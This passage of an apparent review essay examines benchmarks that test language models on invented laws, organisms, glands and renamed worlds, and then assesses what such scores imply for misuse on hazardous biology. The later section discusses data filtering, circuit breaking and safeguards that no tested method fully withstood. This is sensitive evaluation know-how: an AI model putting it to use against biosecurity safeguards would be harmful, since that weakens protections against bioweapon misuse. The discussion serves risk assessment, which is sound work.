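|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
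| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 69.4 | 62.5 | 16.7 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 2.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 |

GPT-5 found most of the altered laws when it could measure them directly, so it could infer an unfamiliar law from data it chose to collect. Its score fell by more than half when the same heavily altered laws were part of a complex system.

GPT-5-mini's accuracy also fell by 12 to 16% when Zheng and colleagues added the lowest of four levels of random noise to the measurements. A tool for running code raised GPT-4.1's overall score from 5.8% to 18.9%, probably because the model no longer had to do the arithmetic itself. But the tool lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models used the code to fit an equation early and then stopped looking for a better one, although they describe the evidence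 as only suggestive.

NewtonBench helps the model a good deal by naming the relevant quantities. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, point out that real discoveries often depend on working out which quantities matter. They built 22 simulated worlds with features such as invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that change over time. The model places particles in a world and observes how they move. It then submits a program that predicts their motion and an explanation in words, and must do well on both to pass. The best of 11 models passed about half of the worlds, and the strongest models consistently failed those with hidden features.

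Wiemann and colleagues also ran a version in which the particles' starting positions and speeds were random. The scores of open-source models hardly changed, which suggests that the experiments these models chose were little more informative than random ones.

### Invented organisms

Few published tests invent an organism, an assay or a compound. One medical test asks about a fictional gland. The clearest example from 2026 is the set of simulated organisms in *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues). Like NewtonBench, this test has models run experiments and does not supply the facts in advance.

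A typical LUCA organism has 20 genes, with labels such as G001, that turn one another up or down. The model can't see these connections. It can block or boost a gene, or turn on one of three external signals, and then read three measurements of the organism's condition. In some sessions the organism has a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The model can run up to 31 experiments to look for the fault. It must name the fault before it tries to restore the organism to health, so it can't work out the fault from a successful cure.

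To check whether models relied on real biology, Gogleva and colleagues reversed every connection between genes, so that genes that had raised the activity of others now lowered it. Six of the seven models predicted the results of new experiments about equally well either way. The researchers have since fixed software errors that affected some results, so later versions may give different scores.

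*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), by the same researchers, uses these organisms to find where the models' reasoning goes wrong. At medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. A change to one gene can compensate for a fault in another, so a cure doesn't require the right diagnosis.

Wrong diagnoses rarely came from a lack of evidence. For 43 of the organisms, the first readings fitted more than one fault, but an available experiment could distinguish the true fault from at least one alternative. Models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, but gave the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions.

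Gogleva and colleagues then gave all seven models the same 43 records of past experiments, nearly all from Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the amount of help.

| What the model received with the record | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Two possible causes and the result each one predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| Two possible causes | 51–74% |
| Nothing else | 37–77% |

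When given the predictions, models could find the decisive experiment in a record of about 22. Without them, every model did worse, and the lowest score was about what random guessing between the two causes would give. In the lichen example, deriving the predictions means working out that one rule predicts 10 units at 30 degrees and the other predicts 12.

Gogleva and colleagues conclude that models struggle to predict the results that competing explanations would produce. This looks like a failure to apply a hypothesis, but it may also be partly a failure to infer laws. The models had no description of how the genes were connected, so they had to infer the connections from the same record before they could predict anything.

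When the models ran their own experiments on these organisms, their diagnoses were correct 9% to 58% of the time, compared with 37% to 77% when they read the shared records. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from collecting good evidence.

Models were also poor at recognising an uninformative result. When two causes predicted almost the same reading, the correct answer was that the experiment could not distinguish them, but the models gave that answer only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually chose whichever prediction was closer. The researcher in the fern example makes a similar mistake when she treats a result with two possible explanations as if it had only one.

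### When the supplied science contradicts what a model has learned

Suppose a tester asks for the rate of the moss extract at 80 degrees. According to the notes, the rate halves four times between 40 and 80 degrees, from 16 units to 1. But a model may have learned that heat destroys most enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things, and answer zero. It could be able to do the calculation and still fail because it relied on remembered biology instead of the notes. This is different from failing on material that is merely unfamiliar.

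*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) examines this conflict with questions that change one fact and require two linked facts to answer. For example, if Paris were in Italy, what language would people around the Eiffel Tower speak? Answering requires both the altered fact and real ones, such as the tower's location in Paris. The paper reports that models often ignored the altered fact, and at other times relied on it too heavily and failed to use stored knowledge they still needed.

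Invented material can also lower scores without contradicting anything. *MemoReason* (2026) compares factual and fictitious documents made from the same templates and reports lower scores on the fictitious ones. But in SYNTHWORLDS, invented names did not lower scores when the documents were in the prompt.

Every law in NewtonBench contradicts a real one, so a wrong answer could come from memory or from weak reasoning. GPT-5 found 87.5% of the heavily altered laws when it could measure them directly, which suggests that the contradiction alone rarely caused it to fail. Its score fell to 40.3% when the same laws were part of a complex system. The laws contradict its training just as much there, so the drop must come largely from the added complexity. The results for weaker models are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1's score on directly measured laws fell from 88.2% to 36.8% as the laws became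 more altered, but heavily altered laws are often more complicated as well as further from what the model learned.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, measured familiarity directly and tested newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. They collected 118 problems from scientific papers and altered a published formula for each, usually by adding to it. For example, they added a term to a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake. The models had to find the altered formula by requesting data from a simulator.

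Before this, Huang and colleagues checked which of the published formulas each of the 14 models could write from memory when told only the variables. Every model could do this for 11 problems and none could for 46.

| Published formula | Runs that found at least the published formula | Runs that found the whole new formula |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all models | 92% | 12–13% |
| Known to no model | 61% | 12–13% |

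Familiarity with a published formula helped the models find it, but did not help them find the whole new formula. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all 14 models found the published formula but none found what had been added to it. Memory seems to have interfered, because the models gave the familiar law when the data came from a different one.

However, models found the whole new formula no less often when they knew the published one, so memory did more than interfere. Knowing the published formula gave them most of the new one, but it may also have made them less likely to look for the rest. Among runs that found at least the published formula, about 14% found the whole new one when all models knew the published formula, compared with about 20% when none did. This is consistent with some interference, but the familiar group has only 11 problems. The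 difference could also arise because the runs that found an unfamiliar formula may have come mostly from the stronger models.

An added term can also affect the measurements so little that even a careful scientist would miss it, especially in noisy data like these. GPT-6 found the whole new formula in 42% of all problems and 39% of those whose published formula no model knew, so many of the additions were detectable. No model found the term added in the Beer–Lambert problem, so it is less clear whether that one was detectable.

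## Control conditions that show what the supplied material contributes

An open-book score does not show how much the supplied material contributed. Even on an invented subject, a model can answer some questions by spotting clues in the wording, using general knowledge or recognising something familiar under a new name. To measure the material's contribution, testers change one thing, such as whether the prompt includes the material, and compare the scores.

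### Removing the material

Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks of the 1,899 in CL-bench and gave the tasks to GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning effort. It solved 0.9% of them. With the contexts, it solved 23.7% of the full set.

GPT-5.1 evidently could almost never produce a complete answer from memory. But this is weak evidence that it did not know the individual facts, because CL-bench credits an answer only if it meets every rubric. A model could meet many of the rubrics without the context and still solve almost none of the tasks.

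For example, a model that remembers the budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* meets the rubric about it without reading the supplied material. If its answer misses any other rubric, the task counts as unsolved, and the results don't show that the model recalled the figure.

A model that knew the subject well could also fail because it was missing instructions. For example, it could not work out from expertise in event streams that a record must contain the exact words `Sequence_Gap_Warning`.

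A more informative control would compare the share of rubrics met with and without the context, counting the rubrics about facts and conclusions separately. If GPT-5.1 met 10% of these rubrics without the context and 80% with it, most of the facts must have come from the context. If it met 60% without the context, memory could have supplied many of them. A solving rate of 0.9% could occur in either case.

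### An organ that does not exist

Test scores can understate what a model knows if grading is strict, and multiple-choice questions can make it appear to know things it can't. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge*, showed the multiple-choice problem using an invented gland called the Glianorex. A physician briefly described the gland's discovery, anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the description into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote exam questions from it. The test has 488 questions, in English and French, each with four options.

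Without the textbook, the models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, averaged 63.8% on the test, compared with 25% for random guessing. Two physicians each answered 100 of the English questions and scored 27%. They reported that they had to guess because the questions relied heavily on invented terms.

Griot and colleagues then looked for the source of the models' success by giving DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, only part of each question.

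| What DeepSeek-V3 received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The four options only | 46.5% |
| The question and the options | 70.1% |
| The question and the options, with step-by-step reasoning | 70.3% |

Given only the answer options, the model scored about 21 points above chance, and adding the question raised its score by another 24 points. The model had none of the textbook's facts in any of these conditions.

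To see how options can give clues, take a question about the invented Orrin lamp: why do its keepers trim the wick at dusk?

- A: It is a custom.
- B: Trimming removes a crust of soot that cools the flame and turns it yellow.
- C: Every lamp always needs trimming.
- D: It saves money.

Someone who has never heard of the lamp would probably choose B, the only option that describes a mechanism. They might reject C because statements with "always" tend to be wrong in exams. The question helps too, since trimming the wick of a real lamp removes burnt material.

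DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning contained similar arguments. One answer included the claim that highly specific answers are "often correct when other choices are generic". Others relied on the assumption that an invented disease would behave like real autoimmune diseases, or on made-up facts about the gland, which usually led to a wrong choice. Option length did not seem to affect the model's choices, because the options it chose were not significantly longer or shorter than the rest.

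Wrong options can also reveal the answer if the writer makes them by altering the right one. Suppose the options are "7 pell, paid by the sender", "7 pell, paid by the recipient", "5 pell, paid by the sender" and "9 pell, paid by the sender". Three mention the sender and two mention 7 pell, so the first option, which has both, is the best guess for someone who has not seen the tariff.

The difference between the models and the physicians is harder to interpret. Language models wrote the questions, and other models may share their habits in wording right and wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo took a test that it had partly written. Griot and colleagues accept that some of this bias may remain, but they doubt that it explains the whole difference, given how poorly the physicians did. This is not a strong argument, because a physician could easily miss a pattern in the wording that another model would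 pick up. Models might therefore score much lower on questions about the Glianorex written by people. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can score well above chance on an invented subject without any of the facts.

Models with higher scores on MedQA, a benchmark of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, also tended to score higher on the English Glianorex questions. Griot and colleagues suggest that some of the progress on medical benchmarks may come from better pattern recognition. Alternatively, stronger models may do better on the two tests for different reasons. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) cites research in which models sometimes chose the right answer to a medical question even when key parts of the question were missing.

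### How much the material added

Griot and colleagues did not test the models with the textbook in the prompt, so their study can't show how much it would have helped. If a model scored 64% without the textbook and 82% with it, the textbook would have added 18 points, and the other 64 would not be evidence that the model could use it.

But 18% probably underestimates how often the model used the textbook, because the model may also have used it on questions it would have guessed correctly anyway. Without the textbook, the model would miss 36% of the questions. With it, the model gets half of those (18%) right. If the textbook is equally useful for the other questions, the model answers about half of all the questions from the textbook and guesses the rest with 64% success, for a total score of 50% + 0.64 × 50% = 82%.

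A test with open answers avoids much of this difficulty because it has no answer options that could give the model clues. However, open answers are harder to mark, as CL-bench's long lists of rubrics show.

### People who answer without reading

Removing the material is an old idea in educational testing. The SAT, an admissions test for American colleges, has reading questions about a supplied passage. In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, a 1993 report for the testing organisation ETS, Powers and Wilson describe it as reasonably well established that people can answer some reading questions without the passage, even on a carefully made test.

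Katz and colleagues published experiments in 1990 and 1991 in which people answered SAT reading questions without seeing the passages. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a later reply to their critics, people answered many of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and those who did well without the passages also tended to do well with them. Katz and colleagues concluded that a substantial part of the score had little to do with understanding the passage. Freedle and Kostin disputed that conclusion in 1994.

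The correlation alone does not prove their point, because people with a large vocabulary and wide general knowledge may be good both at guessing without a passage and at understanding one. The number of correct answers without the passages is more direct evidence that the questions contained clues to the answers.

*Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* reports a similar experiment with two forms of a later version of the SAT. People without the passages again scored much better than chance, and the researchers judged more than 60% of the questions to be flawed.

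SAT passages are about real subjects, so readers can draw on what they already know. The physicians had no such knowledge of the Glianorex, and they scored about the same as random guessing. A tester who had tried the Glianorex questions only on people would have concluded that nobody could answer them without the textbook. The control therefore has to use the same models as the test.

### Unfamiliar material becomes familiar

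Testers also have to repeat the control for newer models, which may not need the documents that earlier models needed. On MuSiQue, for example, Llama-3.3-70B scores over 26 without the documents.

The questions may have leaked into the model's training data, but a model can sometimes answer a question it has never seen by combining facts it has learned about real people and places. When Gu and colleagues generated new questions about real people and places for SYNTHWORLDS, four models scored between 17 and 22 without documents. The comparison with MuSiQue is rough because the two tests may differ in difficulty, but it suggests that knowledge of the facts could explain much of the MuSiQue score.

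Gu and colleagues give another example, ToolQA, a 2023 benchmark meant to distinguish questions that required outside information from those a model could answer from memory. It included school mathematics problems that ChatGPT had got wrong, but later research suggested that newer models may have memorised many of the answers.

The 0.9% on CL-bench is likewise a result for GPT-5.1 alone, so it is not evidence about models trained after the tasks went online.

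### Two worlds with the same facts

Testing a model on an invented subject shows only what it can do without stored knowledge. To measure how much the model normally relies on that knowledge, SYNTHWORLDS compares its performance in a familiar world with its performance in an unfamiliar copy of that world.

Gu and colleagues started with Wikidata, which stores each fact as a link between two things, such as Ryan Reynolds and his birthplace, Vancouver. Their software began with popular subjects and followed their links to collect a closely connected set of facts. It limited the most common types of link so they wouldn't dominate the collection.

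A language model then replaced the names. A city's new name had to suit a city, and related names had to stay related. Vancouver became Metronis, so George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, became Altheon Metronis. Gu and colleagues also moved every date by 39 years, which preserved the order of events and the time between them. They left out populations and physical measurements, because a mountain 8,848 metres high is recognisable as Everest whatever its name.

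GPT-5-mini first wrote a document about each person, place or thing using the invented names, to keep out remembered facts. If it had written about Austria under its real name, it might have added something about Vienna. The model then marked each invented name and replaced it with the real one to create a matching document.

This produced two sets of 6,290 documents, although the paper's introduction gives the number as 6,920. Each set contains about 161,000 facts. Two researchers compared 798 of the facts with the documents and found no contradictions.

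Gu and colleagues also checked whether the false names hid what the documents described. They told GPT-5-mini that a document described something real under a false name and asked it to work out what it was. They then removed every document whose subject it identified.

### Question answering in both worlds

Each of the 1,200 questions has matching versions for the two worlds. Answering it requires two to four facts from different documents, and the question leaves out the names that connect them. In the invented world, the question about Ryan Reynolds's birthplace becomes "Who is the namesake of the city where Derek Veylan was born?" The model has to find out from one document that Veylan was born in Metronis and from another that the city is named after Altheon Metronis.

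Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as the score with real names minus the score with invented names. The table lists the score with real names first in each pair.

| Model | No documents | Needed documents supplied | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 / 0.2 | 88.1 / 90.1 | 49.8 / 24.4 | 54.3 / 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 / 0.6 | 75.4 / 80.3 | 37.3 / 17.2 | 46.8 / 38.3 |
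| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 / 1.6 | 66.4 / 76.7 | 41.0 / 20.2 | 30.7 / 18.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 / 1.8 | 73.6 / 82.8 | 43.5 / 22.1 | 38.3 / 23.6 |

Without documents, the models scored close to zero in the invented world, so they could rarely work out the answers from the questions alone. With the needed documents in the prompt, all four models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. The difference for GPT-5-mini is small enough to be due to chance, but the two gpt-oss models scored 9 to 10 points higher with invented names.

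The gap was large when the models depended on a search system, which found fewer of the right documents in the invented world. For GPT-5-mini, a single search found 56% of the needed documents with real names and 45% with invented ones. Gu and colleagues think this difference is the main cause of the gap, and suggest that search systems built on language models may work less well on unfamiliar subjects.

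Memory probably widened the gap further, because when a search finds only one of two needed documents, a model may still recall the missing fact if it is about Ryan Reynolds, but not if it is about Derek Veylan.

Repeated searches, in which the model reasons about what it has found before searching again, narrowed the gap for every model. For GPT-5-mini, the gap fell from 25.4 points to 16.2, mainly because the score with invented names rose. Repeated searches lowered most of the gpt-oss models' scores, as these models struggled to follow the required format.

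### Finding a way between pages

The other task is a navigation game in which the model follows links from one document to another, for example from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds. The model can take up to 30 steps, and the shortest route never needs more than 11. In one condition, the model sees only the links on each page. In the other, it can also read the target page and each page it visits. The table shows how often each model reached the target, again with the result for real names first.

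| Model | Links only | Links and page text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50.8% / 19.8% | 52.3% / 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1% / 15.6% | 41.5% / 28.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.6% / 13.2% | 31.5% / 22.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% / 16.2% | 45.6% / 30.3% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 45.3% / 17.4% | 49.4% / 31.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.6% / 16.2% | 45.4% / 28.5% |

Knowing the real world makes this game much easier. A model that sees a link to the University of Toronto can guess that it leads towards other Canadian subjects, including Ryan Reynolds, but it can't make a similar guess from a link to the invented University of Metrovale.

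The page text helped more in the invented world, where it partly replaced the missing knowledge. GPT-5-mini's success rate rose by about 11 points with invented names but by less than 2 with real ones. The gap between real and invented names shrank for every model but remained at least 9 points.

Gu and colleagues also counted how often the models' written reasoning included something real that had not appeared on any page they had visited. For example, one model's reasoning on the way to the page about the Brussels metropolitan area included the fact that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When the models had only links, at least one such thing appeared in 48% of GPT-5-mini's steps and 60% of Gemini's. When they had the page text, the figures fell to 35% and 15%.

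The remaining gap is consistent with the question-answering results. In the navigation game, the model can read only the target page and the pages it has visited, so it usually has to choose a link before reading the page it leads to. With real names, it can use what it already knows to fill in what it has not read. In the question-answering condition where invented names caused no disadvantage, the prompt contained all the needed facts.

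### Reading the knowledge advantage gap

Suppose that without documents, a model scores 50 with real names and 0 with invented ones. With documents, it scores 80 and 60, respectively.

| | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Open book | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The documents raised the score with invented names by 60 points and the score with real names by 30, which narrowed the gap between them by 30 points. The facts in the prompt made up for much of what the model could not retrieve from its training.

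The gap does not measure how well the model reasons. A model that scores 20 in both worlds has the same gap, zero, as one that scores 90 in both.

A gap can also shrink because one of the scores has reached the top of the scale. Suppose the tester replaces the questions in the example with easier ones, which would add 30 points to each open-book score if the scale had no maximum. The score with invented names rises from 60 to 90. The score with real names would rise from 80 to 110, but the maximum is 100. The gap falls from 20 to 10 although the model has not changed.

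The practical limit can be lower than 100. The SYNTHWORLDS question-answering scores measure word overlap, so a correct answer loses points if its wording differs from the expected answer. Some questions may also have a mistake in the answer key. If a test's practical limit is about 90, scores of 88 and 90 would be close whatever the difference in the model's underlying ability. GPT-5-mini, which had the highest scores when the documents were supplied, also had the gap closest to zero. With only four models, this could be a coincidence, but a tester could check whether the limit caused it by adding harder questions.

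A similar problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, because the gap can't exceed the score with real names. Without documents, GPT-5-mini scored 21.6 with real names, and the gap was 21.4. After a single search, it scored 49.8, and the gap was 25.4. Gu and colleagues conclude from the wider gap that a single search reinforces the models' reliance on stored knowledge. But as a share of the score with real names, the gap fell from 99% to 51%, which suggests that this reliance decreased. Testers therefore need to report both scores and the gap.

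### What stays the same after renaming

Renaming removes the link between a name and what the model remembers about it. Gu and colleagues intentionally left domain-general knowledge in place, so a model can still do arithmetic, work out that the parent of a parent is a grandparent, and assume that a university with a medical school trains doctors. If renaming had also disrupted this knowledge, a model might have scored lower because the world was strange rather than because the facts were unfamiliar.

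The invented countries also have the same connections to their cities, universities and famous people as the real ones do. A model can benefit from knowing how countries, cities and universities usually relate, even if it doesn't recognise any particular country. For example, it might guess correctly that a page about a university links to the city where it stands.

A renamed entity can still be recognizable. An invented name can hint at the original, as "Torioka" would for Tokyo, because it still sounds Japanese. Words left unchanged can also identify the entity. Gu and colleagues renamed only capitalized words, so the element einsteinium kept its name. A document stating that it was named after a certain scientist would have revealed who the scientist was, so they removed such documents.

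The check on the disguise also has limits. GPT-5-mini had to identify each subject from a single document, but a prompt with ten related documents contains more clues. A newer model might also recognise subjects that GPT-5-mini could not. The low scores without documents show only that the questions do not reveal the real names, so the documents could still reveal them.

SYNTHWORLDS tests models on unfamiliar facts about familiar kinds of things. A renamed city is still a city, so a model doesn't have to learn a new concept to read about it. Camlang and NewtonBench are more demanding in this respect because the grammar or the law is new as well as the names. Gu and colleagues suggest extending their method to computer code by renaming libraries and functions, but a renamed function that sorts a list would still be easy to recognise by what it does.

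Disguising a text may also make it harder to read, which would lower scores for reasons unrelated to memory. This was a concern with the disguised linguistics puzzles, where the new spellings made the task harder for people too. It does not seem to have been a problem in SYNTHWORLDS, since models read the documents with invented names at least as well as the other documents.

### Controls for a sound test

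A test needs several controls because each rules out a different explanation for a score. The island's postal tariff can illustrate them. An 80-gram letter to a northern village costs 5 pell on a market day: 3 for the first 50 grams and 2 for the rest. The letter weighs less than 100 grams, so the price does not double.

| Change to the test | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| Remove the tariff | If the model still often answers 5 pell, the question gives the answer away or the tariff is familiar. |
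| Show only the answer options | If the model does better than chance, the options contain clues. |
| Remove only the market-day rule | The answer should change to 10 pell. If it stays at 5, the model was not relying on that rule. |
| Raise the price of the first 50 grams to 4 pell | The answer should change to 6 pell. If it does not, the model did not use the new price. |
| Replace the tariff with an unrelated text of the same length | If the score rises as much as it does with the tariff, the content of the tariff is not the cause. |
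| Use the same tariff with the name of a real post office | If the score changes, stored knowledge is helping or interfering. |
| Supply only the lines needed, instead of a long handbook | If the score rises, the model had trouble finding the rules in the handbook. |
| Give the tariff to people who have never seen it | If someone answers correctly and can explain the steps, the tariff contains enough information. |

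Each control needs a question whose answer depends on the material that the control removes or changes. A 120-gram letter cannot test the market-day rule, because it is too heavy for the exception and costs 14 pell whether or not the rule is included. Changing a price also gives a clearer result in an invented domain than in a familiar one, where the model may fail because the real price was in its training data.

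Published tests usually include only some of these controls. The Zhuang experiment, for example, included a random rule. Camlang had a human learner but no reported test with the dictionary alone. SYNTHWORLDS compares several conditions in both worlds. People checked its documents and questions but did not take the test.

Testers need to record partial credit in every condition, because all-or-nothing grading can hide remembered facts. They also need enough questions to tell a real difference from luck, and fresh material when a new model may have seen the old. Fresh material is easier to produce when software generates the test. SYNTHWORLDS cost $372 in language-model fees, about half of it for checking the disguise, and Gu and colleagues estimate that a new version could cost close to $200.

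## What the tests say about misuse by people who bring their own literature

An invented moss is harmless, but a model's score on questions about it may help testers judge a dangerous case, in which someone gives the model real papers on a hazardous subject and asks it to work from them. The argument for using the score this way has three premises:

- A malicious user can obtain the relevant literature.
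- A model that reasons well over unfamiliar material will also reason well over that literature.
- This kind of reasoning is what the user lacks.

If all three are true, a high score on a harmless subject is a sign that people could misuse the model on a hazardous subject, even if it has learned nothing about that subject.

### Obtaining the literature

Anyone can search for scientific papers online and read many for free. A malicious user still has to know which ones matter, and putting together a good collection can be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues mention that WMDP, a set of documents and test questions on subjects related to weapons, cost over $200,000 to make. They suspect a truly hazardous collection would require expertise that is harder to obtain. But WMDP has more than 24,000 documents on biology alone, and someone with a specific question may need only a few.

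Some useful knowledge isn't in any paper. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, includes 60 multiple-choice questions that test such knowledge. To answer some, a person would have to track down the researchers who wrote relevant papers or know people in the field. To answer others, they would need to have tried the procedure themselves.

GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of these questions correctly, or 90% if refusals count as correct, compared with 80% for the experts. Gaps in the literature therefore offer less protection if a model can fill them, although the answer options may have contained clues, as they did in the Glianorex test.

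### Supplying what a model never learned

The *Deep Ignorance* experiment provides the most direct evidence that supplied papers can replace missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they first removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set because they contained terms from a list related to hazardous biology. The filtered models did no better than chance on tests that prevented them from comparing answer options, and their unrelated abilities did not noticeably suffer.

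For the open-book test, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, but they only had to find a fact stated in it. They were also weaker than other open models of similar size, so the experiment doesn't show whether a strong filtered model could combine findings from several papers.

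Filtering may become more effective as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering lowered scores on the removed subject more in the larger models. But a larger model might also be better at using papers that a user supplies.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, additional training that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking had difficulty answering the questions correctly even when the answer was in the prompt. However, no safeguard in the study withstood every attack.

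The researchers also see a benefit in models' ability to use material they weren't trained on. A company that keeps its model's weights private could leave hazardous documents out of the training data, then provide them in a database that only trusted users can access.

### How an invented-domain score can understate the risk

In an invented domain, a model has no prior knowledge of the subject to draw on. But when it reads real papers, it may recognise a method, recall a result missing from them or notice an implausible number. In Brilli and Georgila's study, predictions about drug programmes became much less accurate when codes hid the names of genes and diseases.

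The size of this advantage depends on how complete the papers are. In SYNTHWORLDS, real names gave models no advantage when the prompt contained every needed fact, but a large one when models had to search. Someone who gives a model a few real papers will probably leave out some facts it needs, so its stored knowledge is likely to help.

This matters less for a model trained on filtered data, which lacks much of the same background knowledge that is missing in an invented domain. A score on an invented domain should therefore better predict what a filtered model could do with hazardous papers than what an unfiltered model could do with them.

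Scores can also be low because the test gives the model little help. GPT-5.1 solved more CL-bench tasks after writing itself a checklist, and a persistent user might get a similar improvement. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or other tools could reveal more ability.

Anthropic emphasises the opposite problem in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026). It designs its automated tests to draw out as much of a model's ability as possible, and reports that even expert researchers find this difficult in real scientific work. The two positions are compatible because a test can underestimate what the most skilful user could get from a model while overestimating what a typical user would get.

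### How it can overstate the risk

The writer of an invented test usually makes sure that the material is complete, consistent and relevant. Someone working from real literature has to find the papers, decide which to trust and reconcile those that disagree. Finding the papers can alone be a serious obstacle, as the search results in SYNTHWORLDS showed.

Suppose two papers report how fast the moss extract bleaches pigment at 20 degrees. One gives 4 units a minute and the other gives 7. If the rate doubles every 10 degrees, it should reach either 16 or 28 units a minute at 40 degrees. The calculation is easy, but the model has to choose which starting figure to use.

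According to an appendix to the second paper, the mixture also contained fern juice, which bleaches 3 units a minute by itself. The extract's own rate was therefore 7 − 3 = 4, which matches the rate in the first paper. If the second team had not mentioned the juice, a reader could not have resolved the disagreement from these papers. A test that supplies only the first paper avoids this problem.

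Anthropic reports a test in which models predicted whether altered versions of a harmless virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. In some conditions, the models could train a prediction program on public data, some of which was potentially misleading. Claude Opus 5 and another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, assessed this problem similarly, but Opus 5 corrected for it more consistently and made better predictions. Recent models can evidently recognise some unreliable data, but they don't always correct for it.

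A model that does well on short, well-defined tasks may not do well on a longer project. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests. Anthropic also gave both models 24 hours to plan and carry out the design of 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle protein and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another, because it spent too long checking its work. Three attempts in total are too few for a firm comparison, but Anthropic gave the result weight when it judged Opus 5 the less capable model for dangerous biological research.

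The best reply to these objections is that strong models can already do some work based on real publications. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says the OpenAI model excels at tasks such as reproducing published AI tools for biology. But a model can check a reproduced tool by running it, and it may have no similar way to check how it has reconciled two conflicting papers.

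The two biases may not cancel out. A model that knows a subject well may do better with three carefully chosen papers than we would expect from its invented-domain score, and much worse with 300 unsorted ones.

### What the user lacks

A model that reasons well over hazardous papers would still add little if the user's main obstacle were something else. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modelled a procedure with potential for misuse.

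The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, including search engines, textbooks, scientific papers and videos. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

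The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the group with models to complete the sequence. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures favoured the group with models. Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (69% compared with 55%). It also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis planned after the trial, they combined the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest reduction to a large increase.

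Both groups in the trial could read the literature online, so the trial measured how much models helped people who already had access to it. Few people in the internet-only group finished, so access to the literature was clearly not enough for most of them. The trial did not measure how well models reason over supplied material, because participants could ask the models anything, and the researchers did not supply a fixed set of documents or compare the models' answers with and without one.

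One explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing laboratory work. This fits with both groups rating YouTube as their most helpful resource, since a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. However, more than half of the internet-only group grew cells successfully, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

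Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on inexperience as a barrier. They base this on their team's combined total of roughly 60 years of laboratory work. The result for growing cells gives their argument some support, but the low completion rate for the whole sequence suggests that inexperience was still a serious obstacle in 2025.

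Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that participants with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

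This weakens the trial as evidence against the misuse argument, because a model that reasons better might have helped more. But novices might still fail with better advice, because they would have to ask the right questions, follow the answers correctly and notice any remaining mistakes.

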